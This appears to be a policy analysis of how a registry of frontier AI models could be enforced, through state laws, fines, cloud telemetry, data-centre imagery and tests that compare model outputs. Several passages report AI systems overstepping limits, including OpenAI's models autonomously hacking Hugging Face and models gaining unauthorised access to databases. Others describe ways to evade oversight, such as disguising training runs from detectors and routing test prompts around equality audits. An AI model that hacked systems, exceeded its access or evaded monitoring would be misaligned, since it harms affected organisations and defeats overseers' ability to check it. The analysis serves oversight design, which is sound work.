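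### What presidents may require of contractors

A 1949 statute lets US presidents issue purchasing directives to make federal procurement economical and efficient. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), an appeals court let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price guidelines because it saw a close enough link between the guidelines and what the government paid. Courts have been stricter with some later orders. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labour law allowed such replacements. In 2022 and 2023, three appeals courts ruled against President Biden's attempt to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees.

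A narrow registration condition looks safe under these rulings, because a buyer that asks about a model's size, developer and testing is plainly trying to purchase sensibly. The broad form is much closer to the vaccine requirement, because it regulates what contractors do in work the government isn't paying for. A president who imposed it without Congress would probably lose in at least some courts. If Congress passed a law making registration voluntary, *Reich* suggests that a president couldn't use contracts to make it compulsory.

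### State purchasing and the December 2025 order

States also buy AI, and a state that can't pass a registration law might try a purchasing rule instead. The main limit on such rules comes from *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The Supreme Court held that the state was punishing conduct that federal law already governed, and that calling the punishment a purchasing decision made no difference. But in the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement on its own construction project, because a private owner might have wanted the same terms.

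A state that bought only registered models would resemble the Massachusetts agency, but one that refused to buy anything from companies that had broken a federal registration law would repeat Wisconsin's mistake. No such federal law exists yet, so *Gould* leaves states fairly free to set their own purchasing rules for now. They would have less freedom if Congress created a federal registry with its own penalties.

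Congress could also override state AI laws directly. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told officials to draft a federal law that would displace state AI laws that conflict with national policy, but to exclude some subjects, including the states' own procurement and use of AI. If Congress followed that plan, New York might lose the power to demand disclosure statements from developers in general, but it could probably still refuse to buy a model whose developer hadn't filed one.

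The carve-out gives states limited protection. It applies only to the draft law, which Congress can change, and not to the Justice Department task force that the same order created to sue states over their AI laws. It also covers only a state's own procurement, which clearly includes the models a state buys. A state would have a much harder time using it to defend rules on which models its contractors, such as road builders and caterers, could use in their private work.

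## The case for penalising developers directly

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and most of those that can are well known. On one view, this makes gatekeepers unnecessary. An agency could list the companies, check which had registered their models, and fine the rest. Buyers wouldn't have to check whether a model was registered, and cloud providers wouldn't have to question their customers.

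Direct penalties also reach a developer that trains a model in its own data centre and uses it only in-house. The other methods mostly miss such a developer, but it has an address and a bank account, so the state can fine it like any other company.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan on regulating companies

The best support for this view comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which addresses the slightly different question of what should bring a developer under regulation in the first place. (Ball also wrote the plan for rewarding developers who join private standard-setting bodies.) Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide this by how much a company spends, not by the properties of any one model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans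 to in the current one.

By one count, the United States has between five and ten frontier developers. Legislators and officials, who are mostly not AI experts, should find it easier to keep track of those companies than of their models. Regulating companies also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. Developers could report at regular intervals on what they are training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between.

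A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries so that none passes $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that the trick would be unusually obvious in an industry with so few firms. They worry more that companies well behind the frontier may one day build dangerous models too, and they admit they don't have a very good answer.

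The case for direct penalties is an inference from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who don't discuss gatekeepers or fines. If only five to ten companies matter and everyone knows their names, an agency doesn't need buyers' help to find them. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can also pay a substantial fine. This seems right, but it only shows that officials can find the companies. They may still not know how many models a company has, or which are large enough to require registration.

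California's frontier AI law, SB 53, addresses part of this problem. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a particular company. A revenue or spending test would be much easier to verify than a compute test, because accountants already audit revenue and spending.

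### New York's disclosure statement

New York will soon try a similar approach. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any "large frontier developer". This means a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2027, such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file.

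The duty covers development, so it can begin before training, whereas McKernon and colleagues would wait until public deployment. It also covers a model that the developer never sells, but only if the developer builds or runs at least part of it in New York.

The statement is short. It must give:

- the names under which the company does business, its main address and its New York offices;
- its large owners, meaning everyone who holds at least 5% of a private company or held that much in the past five years, but only holders of 50% or more if the company is publicly traded;
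- three contacts, the first of whom must answer officials' questions.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or any of the information changes materially. It also pays a share of the costs of the new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that runs the scheme. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

New York will therefore register developers, not models. The act doesn't require the statement to give any model's name, training compute or test results, so a company with twelve frontier models could file the same form as a company with one. The office could ask for more, since the act lets it decide what the form must contain and add reporting requirements by regulation. For now, the nearest equivalent to a registry entry is the transparency report a developer must publish on its own website when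 it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions, but it doesn't have to give the training compute. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

The fee may help with enforcement because it gives developers a reason to report rivals that don't file. Suppose the office costs $8 million a year and eight developers each pay $1 million. If one of them doesn't file, the other seven pay about $1.14 million each. The act requires only "pro rata shares", so the office might instead divide the cost in proportion to revenue, but the developers that file would still pay more for each one that doesn't.

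### What a year without filing would cost

After giving notice and holding a hearing, the office may charge a developer $1,000 for each day without a required statement, plus any fee the developer owes. The same daily penalty applies to false information that the developer fails to correct. A full year without filing therefore costs $365,000 in penalties, or 0.07% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Anthropic would have earned that amount in about 14 minutes at its February 2026 rate of revenue.

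The state's attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley reads this as covering the disclosure statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and under the act the daily penalty is added to any other. If Wiley is right, the first year could cost a developer up to $1.365 million plus the fee. The daily penalty alone would take 1,000 days to reach the attorney general's maximum for a first violation.

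McKernon and colleagues favour a fine based on turnover. At an illustrative rate of 1%, a company just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold would pay about $5 million, and a company with $14 billion in revenue would pay $140 million. The larger fine is more than 380 times what New York's daily penalty would add up to over a year.

Even so, $1,000 a day may be enough for the form New York uses. A company's lawyers could complete it in a day or two, and most of the answers are not secret, so a developer gains almost nothing by not filing. A full registry entry, however, could lead to further rules. If avoiding those rules were worth $20 million a year to a developer, the fine would have to exceed that amount even if officials were certain to notice and act. A state that turned New York's form into a registry of models would also need to raise the penalty.

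A legislature could also tie the fine to the cost of the model's computing. California's vetoed SB 1047 set penalties at up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. Officials would find such a fine much harder to calculate than one based on turnover, because an unregistered developer has not told them how much computing it used.

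### Sanctions in California and Illinois

Illinois enacted a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies New York's filing duty almost word for word. California's SB 53, whose penalty clause appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), does not require such a filing.

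| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement identifying the developer | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Penalty for not filing it | – | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Maximum for failing to publish or send a required document | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
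| Who can sue for the larger penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Some duties in these laws carry no penalty. All three states require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report for a new model and to report serious incidents. But the larger penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as does the requirement in New York and Illinois to file a statement. A careless domestic firm with revenue of $200 million could train a model using more than 10^26 operations, publish nothing and owe no fine under any of these acts.

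The New York and Illinois filing clauses also contain a drafting error. They impose the daily penalty on anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but both acts define only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A judge would probably ignore the mistake, but a reluctant developer could raise it at the hearing.

Illinois is the first state to require audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An independent auditor with access to internal documents might notice that a developer had released a frontier model without a transparency report. However, the audit doesn't cover the separate duty to file a statement. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and a company hiding from the state altogether will not hire one.

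California has moved towards lower fines. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million, and at that level a large developer will probably care more about the bad publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The federal proposals also focus on developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July, is the closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's plan because it bases coverage on spending on AI research and development. Larger developers would have more demanding duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports among the requirements, but mentions no fines.

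A bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September would go further. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

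Blocking a release could cost a developer far more than any state fine. If a new model would earn $5 billion a year, each week of delay could cost about $96 million, roughly what New York's daily penalty would total over 260 years. But the draft would let officials block a model for being unsafe, not for being unregistered. It would also override state AI laws, so it might end the filing requirements in New York and Illinois without replacing them.

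Two other proposals would let officials shut down models already in use. In July, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed emergency shutdown powers for his state, along with mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Like the Senate draft, these plans target dangerous models, so an unregistered model that nobody considered dangerous would stay in use. Both plans would also work better with a registry, because officials need to know a model exists before they can order its shutdown.

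Private lawsuits are another option. In October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. This would do little to enforce registration, since failing to register rarely injures anyone. The New York and Illinois acts give private parties no right to sue over violations.

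In these accounts, all the federal proposals put their duties on developers. None of the accounts mentions a duty for cloud providers, buyers or government contractors to check anything.

### How well developers report on themselves

Direct penalties leave officials heavily dependent on what developers tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. Its writers include Cuéllar, who co-wrote the original registry proposal with two others. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point", because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

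Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record. The legislatures of California and New York both found that the major developers routinely published safety frameworks, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. California's SB 53 made disclosure compulsory in January 2026, so there is less than a year of experience with mandatory disclosure.

Serious events can also go unreported without anyone breaking the law. The sponsors of the Homeland Security bill cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, autonomously and without OpenAI intending it. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which must fall into one of four categories:

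- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

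A model that broke into another company's systems, hurt nobody and did modest damage would fit none of these categories unless it had also deceived its developer. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face hack. The gap is partly deliberate. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have also gained unauthorised access to external databases, and conclude that California must make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents.

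Developers also have a good deal of control over when the duty to report an incident begins. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. New York allows 72 hours, starting only when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Both states require developers to regularly summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a developer that carries out fewer assessments has less to summarise. Members of the public can report incidents too, but officials have to read only developers' reports.

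Evidence about incident reports applies only partly to registration. Often nobody outside the company knows about an incident, whereas anyone can compare New York's list of filers with a list of the leading AI companies. Unregistered models are easier to detect than unreported incidents but harder to detect than unregistered companies, because the public can see a release but not the training compute, and may never learn about an in-house model unless an employee speaks up. Direct penalties should therefore work well for a register of companies and less well for a register of models.

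### The reply from supporters of gatekeepers

People who want buyers and cloud providers to check registration can accept most of this, but they object that fines work only on companies the government can collect from. A foreign developer with no assets in the country can ignore a fine of $140 million as easily as one of $365,000, because courts abroad generally won't enforce another country's penalties. A legal duty on buyers to check registration would still apply to the developer's customers in the country.

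They can also doubt whether a small agency would keep up. It could easily watch ten well-known companies, but the companies at the frontier change. A start-up could raise a few billion dollars, rent a cluster and pass the threshold before officials had heard of it, while its cloud provider would know about it from the first invoice. Even a breach that officials notice may go unpunished, because in all three states only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, and an attorney general's office has many other cases to bring.

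The most important objection is that a fine doesn't stop anyone from using the model. New York's act forbids a large developer to operate without a statement, but the only sanctions it lists are payments. A developer could treat $1,000 a day as a small running cost and go on serving its customers. This matters most when the government wants to suspend a model, since a developer may be willing to pay a great deal to keep a profitable one running.

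As a partial answer, supporters of direct penalties would let officials ask a court to halt the model until its developer files. New York may not need a new law for this, because section 63(12) of its Executive Law already lets the attorney general seek court orders against businesses that persistently break the law. A domestic developer that serves its model through an API can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But a court order would do little about a foreign developer, or about copies of an open-weight model that other companies already run.

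Lawmakers can combine the two approaches. New York will publish a list of developers that have filed, and a buyer can tell whether a supplier's revenue is above $500 million much more easily than it can tell how much computing went into a model. A bank that found a large AI supplier missing from the list would have good reason to ask why. The act doesn't require the bank to check the list, but the state could start by requiring its own agencies to do so before they buy.

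## Whether an unregistered training run can be detected

A training run big enough to require registration needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, so someone outside the company usually knows something about it. The scale follows from a short formula:

training operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that, but that figure relies on a shortcut that developers rarely use in training.) At 40% utilisation, its effective speed is about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days. That is about 96 days on 30,000 chips.

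An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 30,000 of them draw up to 21 megawatts (MW). The rest of the servers and the network also need power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI data centres, puts the total for some designs at 1.74 times the power of the chips alone, which would be about 37 MW here. Cooling and other losses raise that to between 44 and 51 MW, roughly the demand of a small city such as Albany, New York.

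The table shows what a 96-day training run of 10^26 operations would require at 40% utilisation. Newer chips need far less of each resource. Most frontier developers now seem to train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed.

| Chip and number format | Chip-days | Chips for a 96-day run | Power for computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 million | 30,000 | 37 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.5 million | 15,000 | 18 MW |
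| B200, 8-bit | 580,000 | 6,100 | 11 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 165,000 | 1,700 | 6 MW |

The last two power figures assume 1 kilowatt for a B200 chip and 2 for a Rubin. NVIDIA sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so 24 racks would be enough. If the registration threshold stays at 10^26, runs that cross it will become steadily harder to see from outside, and more cloud customers will be able to cross it.

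### What a cloud provider can measure

Providers already have most of the numbers in the formula. Heim and colleagues describe what providers can see without reading a customer's code or data. Billing records list the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and a customer can hardly falsify them. Providers also measure a cluster's power draw and the traffic between its machines, because they need both to keep the service running. Some record how busy each chip is.

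The bill alone can rule some customers out. Someone who rented 1,000 H100s for 96 days can't have reached 10^26 operations on them at any utilisation. The bill is much less useful near the threshold. Running 30,000 H100s for 96 days gives 8.4 × 10^25 operations at 34% utilisation and 1.1 × 10^26 at 45%, so the same bill could be for an exempt model or one that requires registration. The number format, which the bill doesn't show, can also double the total. Experts can get this calculation wrong too. Heim and colleagues say 10^26 operations require 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but those figures multiply out to about 1.6 × 10^26.

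A provider could come much closer to the 10% accuracy that McKernon and colleagues want by using the counters inside the chips, which record how much work the chips actually do. But it would have to collect the readings during the run.

Even an exact total doesn't show what the customer did with the computing power. The customer might have used the 30,000 chips to train one large model, train ten small ones, or answer questions from chatbot users.

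### Telling training from other work

Large-scale training looks different from most other computing. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between the chips and little to or from the internet. Software can learn to recognise such patterns from labelled examples. Heim and colleagues cite earlier research in which such software told different AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but they warn that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware.

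Three teams tested more demanding versions. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated a single meter on a whole data centre's electricity supply.

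| Study | Measurements | Test conditions | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, at most eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current, ten million times a second | 930 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Total power, at least twice a second | Simulation only | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, 1% false alarms |

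These results are impressive, but none comes from a real cluster of frontier size. Rahman and Tajdari's method is the closest to being ready for cloud providers to use, since the readings cost nothing to collect. However, a machine's owner can falsify them, which matters a great deal when the developer owns the machine but little when the developer rents it from the provider. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, but somebody has to attach and guard it.

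The data-centre meter works because chips training one model together work in sync. About once a second, they calculate, pause to exchange results, and start again, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. Chatbot requests arrive at irregular times and produce no steady cycle. Kimpson and colleagues track the training cycle as it drifts over several minutes. Their 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute observation, so judging each one separately would produce nearly three false alarms a day at a site with no large hidden run. They therefore combine observations into a single verdict, which was wrong for 3 of 2,000 simulated days without such a run.

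The meter's main weakness for a registry is that it detects the rhythm of training but, as Kimpson and colleagues accept, can't show how large a run is. They also accept that it would pick up smaller training runs that the rules permit. Some work that isn't training, such as processing a big batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm.

False alarms are manageable if the provider filters by size first. Suppose it runs 1,000 customer jobs, of which 10 are large training runs, and its software flags all 10 but also 3% of the rest, or about 30 false alarms. If it first excludes jobs from customers who couldn't have reached the threshold, and 20 jobs remain, including the 10 training runs, it should expect less than one false alarm. It could then ask the flagged customers about their jobs, or compare the result with what they declared when they rented the machines.

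All three teams also tried to disguise training as something else. On the hardest cases it had not seen before, Rahman and Tajdari's software was right only 43% to 87% of the time. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most successful disguise still escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day. But when they tried that disguise on a small real model, training took about 93% more computing to reach the same quality. For a training run that costs $100 million, a developer would have little reason to pay that much more just to avoid registering, but might do so to avoid rules that could follow from registration.

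*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers get more and more capability from fine-tuning and from computing done while a model is running, and that training a model and running it may also come to look alike. Some newer training methods have the model generate huge numbers of practice answers, which looks very much like serving customers. If a law counts that computing towards the threshold, software that recognises only classic training will count too little.

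### What outsiders can infer about a data centre

An analyst can find large data centres and estimate their computing capacity without help from the provider or the developer. Epoch AI starts with news reports, company statements and satellite images. Most AI data centres have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof to remove the large amount of heat they produce, and they also have backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

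The cooling units are the most informative part. Epoch AI uses their type, number and fan size to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that how much power the computers can use. At one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. But the estimate depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

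Permits help to check the images. A US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may give their capacity, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Permits only describe plans, which can change, but electricity records would show whether a site is running. The 96-day run on H100s would use about 84 gigawatt-hours before cooling, which no utility would overlook, but ordinary billing data is too coarse to show the one-second rise and fall in power use during training.

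The last step is to work out the chips from the power. If nobody has disclosed which chips are inside, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. Epoch AI also maintains estimates of national chip stocks based on customs and production data, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. Such totals can help spot a country or company with much more hardware than it admits to. They don't show what anyone does with the chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government would need customer checks to find that out.

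As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the missing capacity is at sites below about 100 MW. A developer could cross the threshold with 37 MW of H100s or 6 MW of Rubin chips, so many of the sites where an unregistered run could happen are those the database is most likely to miss.

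### The Horinger estimate

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia illustrates what this method can do when the owner discloses little. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had very few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling, enough for about 286 MW of computing.

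In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI then used satellite images to work out which of the four buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. There were also cars parked in front of one building. Three buildings appeared to be in use, with about 170 MW between them.

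Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales four months before each building opened to estimate that the campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

At the effective speed used above for an H100, a campus of the central size could perform 10^26 operations in 36 days. A campus at the bottom of the interval would need 80 days, and one at the top about 21. Even with this fourfold uncertainty, Horinger could produce a model above the threshold several times a year. It is hard to tell from the images whether it has, because they would look much the same if Huawei's customers had spent the whole year running finished models. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users.

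The same problem is worse at the largest American sites. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so if all its chips worked on one model, it could pass 10^26 operations in under three days. Weekly satellite photographs might miss the entire run, and a photograph taken during the run would reveal nothing about it. Epoch AI says it often doesn't know who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use, because AI companies and cloud companies keep their rental deals secret.

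Outside evidence is therefore most useful for deciding whom to question. If a company with no registry entries occupies a 200 MW site, an agency has good reason to write to the company but no basis yet for a fine.

### Training spread over several sites or providers

A developer may train one model at several sites for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or electricity in one place. Each provider then sees only its own part of the training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer methods make it easier to split training this way because they need less communication between sites. It concludes that split training will be hard to detect unless providers share information, but reports uncertainty about how often anyone would attempt it to avoid regulation.

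An agency could add up the providers' usage reports, but total chip-hours, like a single provider's bill, don't show whether the chips were used for training. Any company that serves a popular chatbot will use more than 10^26 operations in a year across its providers without training anything. The reports therefore need to separate training from other work, which is the aim of the classification research. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's argument that training split across providers is detectable, and note that it depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines.

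It would help the agency to know the dates and speeds of training jobs as well as their total operations. Suppose three providers each report 4 × 10^25 operations of training by the same customer. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 could be one model above the threshold or three below it. One model is more likely if the jobs ran in the same eight weeks and exchanged data, while three are more likely if they ran in different years with different staff in charge. The agency would still have to ask the developer how many models were trained, and it would need the ownership details from customer checks to recognise when two customers are subsidiaries of one company.

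Providers could also share information with each other directly. The Commerce Department's unfinished rule for cloud companies, as AGORA reproduces it, would have restricted access to customers' identity records but allowed providers to share "threat information" with each other or with industry groups. A missing registration is not obviously threat information, so a registration law would have to mention it specifically. Either way, foreign providers and developers' own data centres would usually be missing from the total.

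### Methods designed for international agreements

Much of this research has a different purpose, which is to find ways for countries to check that a rival is keeping an agreement to limit AI training. Rahman and Tajdari mention a proposal by Scher and colleagues to monitor or ban large training runs while still allowing finished models to be run. They also mention a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues that sets out six layers of verification. The options include logs kept by the chips, taps on the network between them, interviews with staff, whistle-blowers, and sensors outside the machines.

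These methods need less protection against tampering under a national registry than under a treaty, but they have to provide more information about each training run. Kimpson and colleagues want a power meter that the operator can't touch because a treaty verifier has to assume that a whole government may be lying to it. A domestic agency can demand records, send inspectors and prosecute people who forge documents. However, if a treaty bans large training runs at a site, detecting one is enough to prove a violation. Large runs are legal under a registration law, so the agency has to match each one to a registry entry. To do that it has to find out how large the run was, which is the measurement the power meter does worst.

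Chips that keep trustworthy records could eventually close that gap. Heim and colleagues describe secure areas in modern chips that let a customer prove certain facts about a job without revealing its code or data, although nobody had fully validated this for large-scale use when they wrote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a more ambitious design, still at an early stage, that would use compute accounting to prove that certain operations did not take place. In principle, a developer could then prove that a model took 8 × 10^25 operations and is therefore exempt. This would be very useful to small developers, whose customers currently have to trust what they say. However, it would require suitable chips, and not all of the millions already in use would qualify.

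For now, a developer that trains a model in its own data centre and keeps it in-house is the hardest to check. Satellite images can show that the developer has the capacity for a training run, and a power meter might show that it is training something. To find out the size of the run, the agency would have to ask for the training logs and compare them with electricity bills and chip purchases. Legal protection for whistle-blowers could do more than another sensor to expose false logs.

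## Whether an unregistered model can be detected in use

A developer that trains a model without being detected must still offer it to customers to earn money from it. The developer may offer the model openly without registering it, or pass it off as a registered or exempt model. Testing the model's answers helps mainly in the second case, because investigators can compare them with answers from the model the developer claims to be offering.

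When a model is offered publicly, anyone can see that it is missing from the register, but it may be exempt. If the exemption depends on training compute, no established test can determine that from the model's answers. The developer may also be unknown. In August 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access. Constantin (2026) reports in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the model was free and that its unnamed provider kept every prompt. An agency could not have contacted the developer directly, but it could have asked OpenRouter, which presumably knew where it was sending customers' requests.

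### How a test compares two models' answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two answers to the same question can differ even when one model wrote both. A test therefore has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheap way to do this. The tester needs a reference, which is either a copy of the model that the seller claims to offer or trusted access to one, and then proceeds as follows:

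1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Send each prompt about ten times to the reference model and ten times to the API, with the same settings. This gives 250 answers from each.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Calculate a distance: the average match between two reference answers, plus the average match between two API answers, minus twice the average match between one of each.
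5. Shuffle the 500 answers into two random piles, recalculate the distance, and repeat this, say, 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also match at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, and the shuffles show whether chance could easily produce a distance of 6.

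Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantised, meaning they stored their parameters less precisely to save money, and others carried a watermark. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. When one model had replaced another entirely, the test detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

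In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one company), covering four Llama models and nine companies. Eleven gave answers that deviated from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different developer. But the test doesn't identify the cause of a deviation, which could be quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the settings.

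A registry would probably find this test most useful for enforcing suspensions. If officials suspended a model, its developer could keep selling it under the name of another of its models that is still registered. Officials could check for this by comparing answers from the model now on sale with answers they had saved from both models while both were lawfully on sale. The saved answers would go out of date as developers updated their models, though. The test usually detected even light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so a developer could fail it after a routine update without having done anything wrong.

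### How a seller could pass

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. The provider could recognise likely test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. It could also use the substitute model for only some requests. When a provider answered 20% of requests with a quantised version, the test did no better than chance. Asking a model who made it is even less reliable, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to claim another identity.

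Cai and colleagues also tried text classifiers, which are programs that learn to recognise a model's style. Earlier research had found them about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in one series. When Cai and colleagues used them to tell quantised copies from full versions, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. This matters to a customer who paid for the full version, but much less to a registry, since a quantised copy of a registered model would normally need no new entry. The tricks with prompts and mixing are more serious for a registry. Investigators can make them harder by buying access through ordinary accounts and asking typical customer questions.

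Honest providers can also fail a test that compares their model's answers with those of a known copy. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies of the same models, with randomness switched off, and the answers never matched exactly. Differences in chips and software were the likely reason.

Log probabilities, which show how likely a next token was under the probabilities the model assigned, are stronger evidence because they change noticeably when the weights change. But the tester needs the reference model's weights, and the provider has to release the log probabilities, which Anthropic's API did not do in March 2025.

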